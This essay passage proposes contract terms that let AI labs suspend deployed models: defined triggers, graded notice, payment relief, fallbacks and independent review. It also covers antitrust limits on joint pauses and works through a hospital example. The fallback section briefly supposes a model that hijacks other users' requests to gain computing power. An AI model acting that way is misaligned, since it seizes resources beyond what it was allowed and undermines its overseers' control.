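Many ideas for such terms come from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A deployment correction is a limit that a lab places on a model people are already using. The lab might block some users, cap how often people can use the model, remove a capability, forbid a use, or shut the model down. These corrections work only while the lab controls access to the model, so they don't help with an open model that anyone can download.

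The table separates current practice from proposals. Large partners' confidential contracts may already contain some of the proposed terms.

| Term | Exists today | Still a proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to suspend | Broad rights in standard terms, and labs' internal triggers | A contract clause that names the danger and the evidence required |
| Graded notice | Fixed periods for planned retirements | Notice that gets shorter as the danger grows |
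| Confidential briefing | Embargoes on news of software flaws | Named officials at partners who hear about safety decisions early |
| Payment relief | Catch-up periods in some supply contracts | Suspended minimums and resale rights during a safety pause |
| Fallback | Named replacements for retiring models | A tested fallback for each critical customer |
| Independent finding | Outside evaluators, with no role in customers' contracts | A reviewer who decides whether the lab had grounds to suspend |
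| Written reasons | Incident reports that labs choose to publish | A deadline for explaining the decision to customers |

### A right to suspend with a defined trigger

The contract would name a dangerous capability, describe the evidence needed, and let the lab act as soon as it has that evidence. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone using a model to design a new pathogen. The lab would call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical users, and move everyone else to the previous model.

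OpenAI already uses a precise trigger internally. If its monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity, Help Net Security reports. The rule covers training and internal work, not customers' products, but it shows that a lab can decide beforehand what to do when it is unsure.

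A defined trigger would protect the lab from breach-of-contract claims. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest exempting these emergencies from uptime guarantees, so that a lab isn't under pressure to bring back a dangerous model. The trigger would protect customers too, because a lab that was only short of chips could not use the clause.

A lab could abuse the clause by setting the trigger so low that any model would meet it, but a very narrow trigger would miss dangers nobody foresaw. The contract could let the lab suspend a model for 72 hours over an unlisted danger, after which the lab would owe compensation unless an outside reviewer agreed with the suspension. The clause should also require the narrowest measure likely to work, such as blocking only the dangerous use.

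### Notice graded by urgency

Security researchers already give less notice when the danger is greater. Google's Project Zero team normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, but only seven if attackers are using it. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly classifies medicine recalls by danger. Its most serious class is for products that could well cause serious harm or death, and the recall plan sets out whether the warning must reach wholesalers, pharmacies or patients.

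A lab's contracts could use four levels:

- If the model is already helping people cause serious harm, the lab tells customers as it switches the model off.
- If the lab has found a serious danger but no misuse, it gives one to seven days' notice and restricts the riskiest features immediately.
- If safeguards contain the problem for now, it gives 30 days.
- For an ordinary retirement, it gives at least 60 days, as Anthropic promised in 2025.

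O'Brien and colleagues also propose that labs contact customers in order of need. Labs would notify safety-critical users first, one by one, while an email and a public announcement might be enough for individual subscribers.

Graded notice helps hospitals and emergency services most. Labs might call every problem an emergency to avoid giving notice, and customers might exaggerate their importance to get notice sooner. The lab should therefore check which customers are safety-critical when they sign up, and explain afterwards why it chose the level of notice it gave.

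### Confidential briefings

Each large partner would name two or three people, such as its head of security and a lawyer, who could hear about a decision before the public does. They would agree not to trade on the news or pass it to their sales teams. A reseller could then prepare replacement capacity without giving its own AI products a head start.

Telling only a few companies about a flaw can put the others at a disadvantage, as happened with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer chips. Google's researchers told the chipmakers in June 2017, and a small group of companies worked on repairs in secret. They planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, but the news got out six days early. Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws only then, and had to begin repairs when their larger competitors were well into theirs.

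Secrecy can last for months, but it favours whoever is in the group, so the lab should publish the conditions for joining. It should brief partners only after making its decision, to limit lobbying.

### Payments and idle capacity

A customer should not have to pay for a model while it is suspended, and the customer's minimum spending commitment should exclude that period. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that individual subscribers might get credits and businesses might get money for their losses. They advise labs to work out these costs before releasing a model, so that the expense doesn't discourage them from suspending it later.

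A lab's payments to its suppliers are harder to suspend. Suppose a lab rents $100 million of computing a month and pauses training for one month. If the contract lets it resell the capacity and it gets $60 million, it loses $40 million instead of $100 million. Or the supplier could move that month's service and payment to the end of the contract, three years later, when the lab would owe about $126 million at 8% annual interest.

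Long-term gas contracts offer a precedent. They often let a buyer that has paid for gas it didn't take collect it later. Resale is less attractive because the most likely buyer of AI computing is another AI company, so a lab that resold its computing to help fund a pause could speed up a rival.

A lab that was short of cash might also declare a safety pause to put off its bills. Suppliers could limit payment relief to perhaps 30 days a year and require an independent safety finding first. They would still charge something for the option to pause.

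After regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for safety reasons in March 2019, airlines lost the use of planes they had bought or ordered. That July, Boeing took an after-tax charge of $4.9 billion for concessions to compensate them. Boeing could absorb this, but a smaller company facing such a bill might keep quiet about a fault.

O'Brien and colleagues mention that labs could pool the cost of withdrawing a model, as shipowners pool large losses through mutual insurers known as protection and indemnity clubs. The pool would need entry standards and limits on payouts, or careless labs would leave careful ones to cover their losses.

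### Fallback models and help with switching

The lab and a critical customer would agree in advance on a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or people doing the work by hand. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such plans but warn that some customers will neglect them. A test every few months would show whether the plan worked.

An older model may have the same fault as a newer one. In one scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The lab shuts it down and refuses to bring back earlier versions until it knows whether they could do the same. A hospital therefore needs at least one fallback that doesn't use AI.

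A lab might use a suspension to push customers onto a more expensive model, so the contract should cap the fallback's price. Guaranteeing a fallback would also require the lab to keep an old model running on computers it might prefer to use for something newer. It's reasonable for customers who want that guarantee to pay part of the cost.

### An independent finding and written reasons

A reviewer would decide whether the lab, on the evidence it had at the time, met the conditions for suspending the model. The decision would affect only who pays, because letting the reviewer order the lab to switch the model back on would give the customer something close to a veto.

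British construction law has a useful model for AI contracts. Either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days, and the decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement replaces it. Building work can continue during the dispute. AI contracts should name the reviewer and the criteria in advance, which OpenAI and Microsoft did not do publicly for their AGI panel.

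A reviewer who depends on the lab for repeat business may be reluctant to rule against it. The lab and a customers' association could choose the reviewer together and appoint them for a fixed term at a fixed fee.

The lab's written reasons would cover what it found and when, why a narrower measure would not have worked, and what it was doing to fix the problem. The lab could leave out details useful to attackers. There is precedent in a 2019 EU regulation that required online marketplaces and app stores to give business users reasons when suspending them. Labs' lawyers will be tempted to make the explanation too vague to use in court, but they would have less reason to do so if the contract said that the explanation was not an admission of liability.

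### What evaluators and the White House accord add

Embedded evaluators, the outsiders Amodei wants labs to admit, could supply some of the evidence a reviewer needs. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that they would check whether a lab follows its safety procedures and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

An embedded evaluator has only the access the lab grants, without a bank supervisor's legal powers. Supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, so customers might learn very little even if the banking model were copied successfully. An evaluator's presence makes a false safety claim riskier for the lab, but it doesn't entitle a hospital software firm to be notified. The firm would need a contract that let its reviewer see the evaluator's evidence. The reviewer should be someone other than the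 evaluator, who could hardly judge a suspension impartially after recommending it.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, gives partners even less. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In the one-page accord, the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

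The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as committing labs to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". But none of the four controls requires a lab to warn customers or show them an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't set a common auditor or testing method, so two labs could pass very different audits.

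Cloud companies already give business customers confidential SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess the companies' security controls. An AI lab's large customer could ask for the accord's audit on the same terms and require the lab to tell it about any serious failure the auditor found.

### When competitors pause together

All these terms concern one lab and its partners, so a careful lab may still lose customers while it pauses. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that labs pause together. As *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) summarises the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

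The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab decides alone to pause, under public pressure, there is little risk. A formal agreement to pause carries the most. Labs could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

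Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output, whatever the justification. A joint pause can closely resemble such an agreement, and the commitments, checks and penalties that would make the pause effective would also help prove that an agreement existed.

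Good intentions may not protect labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people outside the market. But even a lab that won could spend years in court facing claims for triple damages.

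Customers may be the ones who sue. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a September case accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The plaintiffs will need more than the chief executives' statements, because companies can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing with each other to slow down.

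There is little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that they asked for views on new ones in February 2026. They later extended the deadline to May 21. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

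Regulators seem unlikely to grant an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading labs from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Both remarks appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In November, most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance.

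The closest existing guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, under which companies can generally share technical information about threats, as opposed to prices, output or business plans. A Mondaq article considers it a good model for sharing news of a flaw in an AI model, but not for agreeing when to release the next one. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The letter would not stop a customer or a state from suing.

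Congress could offer more protection by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests. The Act limits the legal risk of joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output. A narrow amendment could cover temporary pauses after a lab finds a specific danger. If a statute instead ordered labs to stop at a set threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

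Labs that agree on common safety standards could also breach European competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required. Labs that agree on a minimum standard should therefore leave each lab free to exceed it.

For now, the safest course is for each lab to write its own suspension clause, warn competitors about technical dangers, and decide alone whether to pause. Labs should not jointly fix refunds or notice periods, because they compete for customers on those terms.

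### A hospital clause from suspension to resumption

Suppose a firm pays a lab $60,000 a month for a model that schedules operations at 40 hospitals. Their contract contains this clause, which is an invented proposal and not any lab's current terms:

1. The lab may suspend the model at once if it has evidence that the model substantially helps attackers break into computer networks and that its safeguards do not prevent this. It will use the narrowest measure likely to work.
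2. It will phone the firm's emergency contact no later than the moment of suspension, and write within 24 hours.
3. It will provide a tested fallback model at no higher price. The firm will keep a procedure that works without AI, and both sides will test the arrangements every three months.
4. Charges and minimum spending for the suspended model stop. The lab will pay up to half a month's fees towards the cost of switching.
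5. By day 30, the lab will give written reasons and a named reviewer will decide whether it met the conditions in term 1. If it did not, it will pay the firm's direct costs up to three months' fees. The reviewer cannot order it to restore the model.
6. The lab will give 14 days' notice before it ends the fallback and moves the firm to a repaired model. The firm may leave without penalty after 60 days, or if the repaired model no longer does the job.

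At hour 0, the lab's security team confirms that criminals are using the model to break into hospital networks. The officer on duty can suspend the model without first contacting the chief executive. She considers exempting approved hospital suppliers but suspends access for everyone because the criminals may be able to take over the suppliers' accounts, a risk that O'Brien and colleagues also describe.

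A colleague phones the firm as she does so. He gives the time of the shutdown, the name of the fallback and instructions for saving unfinished work, but doesn't explain how the attacks work. The firm switches to an older model that the lab has already checked for the same weakness. Hospitals confirm the next day's operations by hand.

By day 1, the lab has given the firm written notice of which part of the clause it relied on and when the next update will come. Resellers receive the notice at the same time. The firm finds that the older model makes mistakes when an operation needs two surgeons, so staff take over those bookings. The firm pays only for its use of the fallback. The lab preserves its test results and logs for the reviewer.

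By day 30 the firm has spent $45,000 on engineers and $25,000 on overtime. If the reviewer finds that the lab met the conditions, the lab pays $30,000 and the firm bears the other $40,000. If not, the lab pays the full $70,000. With 1,000 similar customers, a justified suspension could cost the lab up to $30 million in these payments, and an unjustified one up to $180 million. The difference discourages false safety claims, although even the smaller sum might make a young company hesitate to suspend service.

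On day 45 the lab says it has repaired the model. O'Brien and colleagues would set a very high bar for bringing it back, with outside testers trying to repeat the attack and checks that the repair has not created new faults. For the next 14 days the firm runs the repaired model on copies of old schedules while the fallback handles real patients. If the new safeguards treat ordinary requests for surgical staff records as an attack, the firm can refuse the repaired model and move to another provider.
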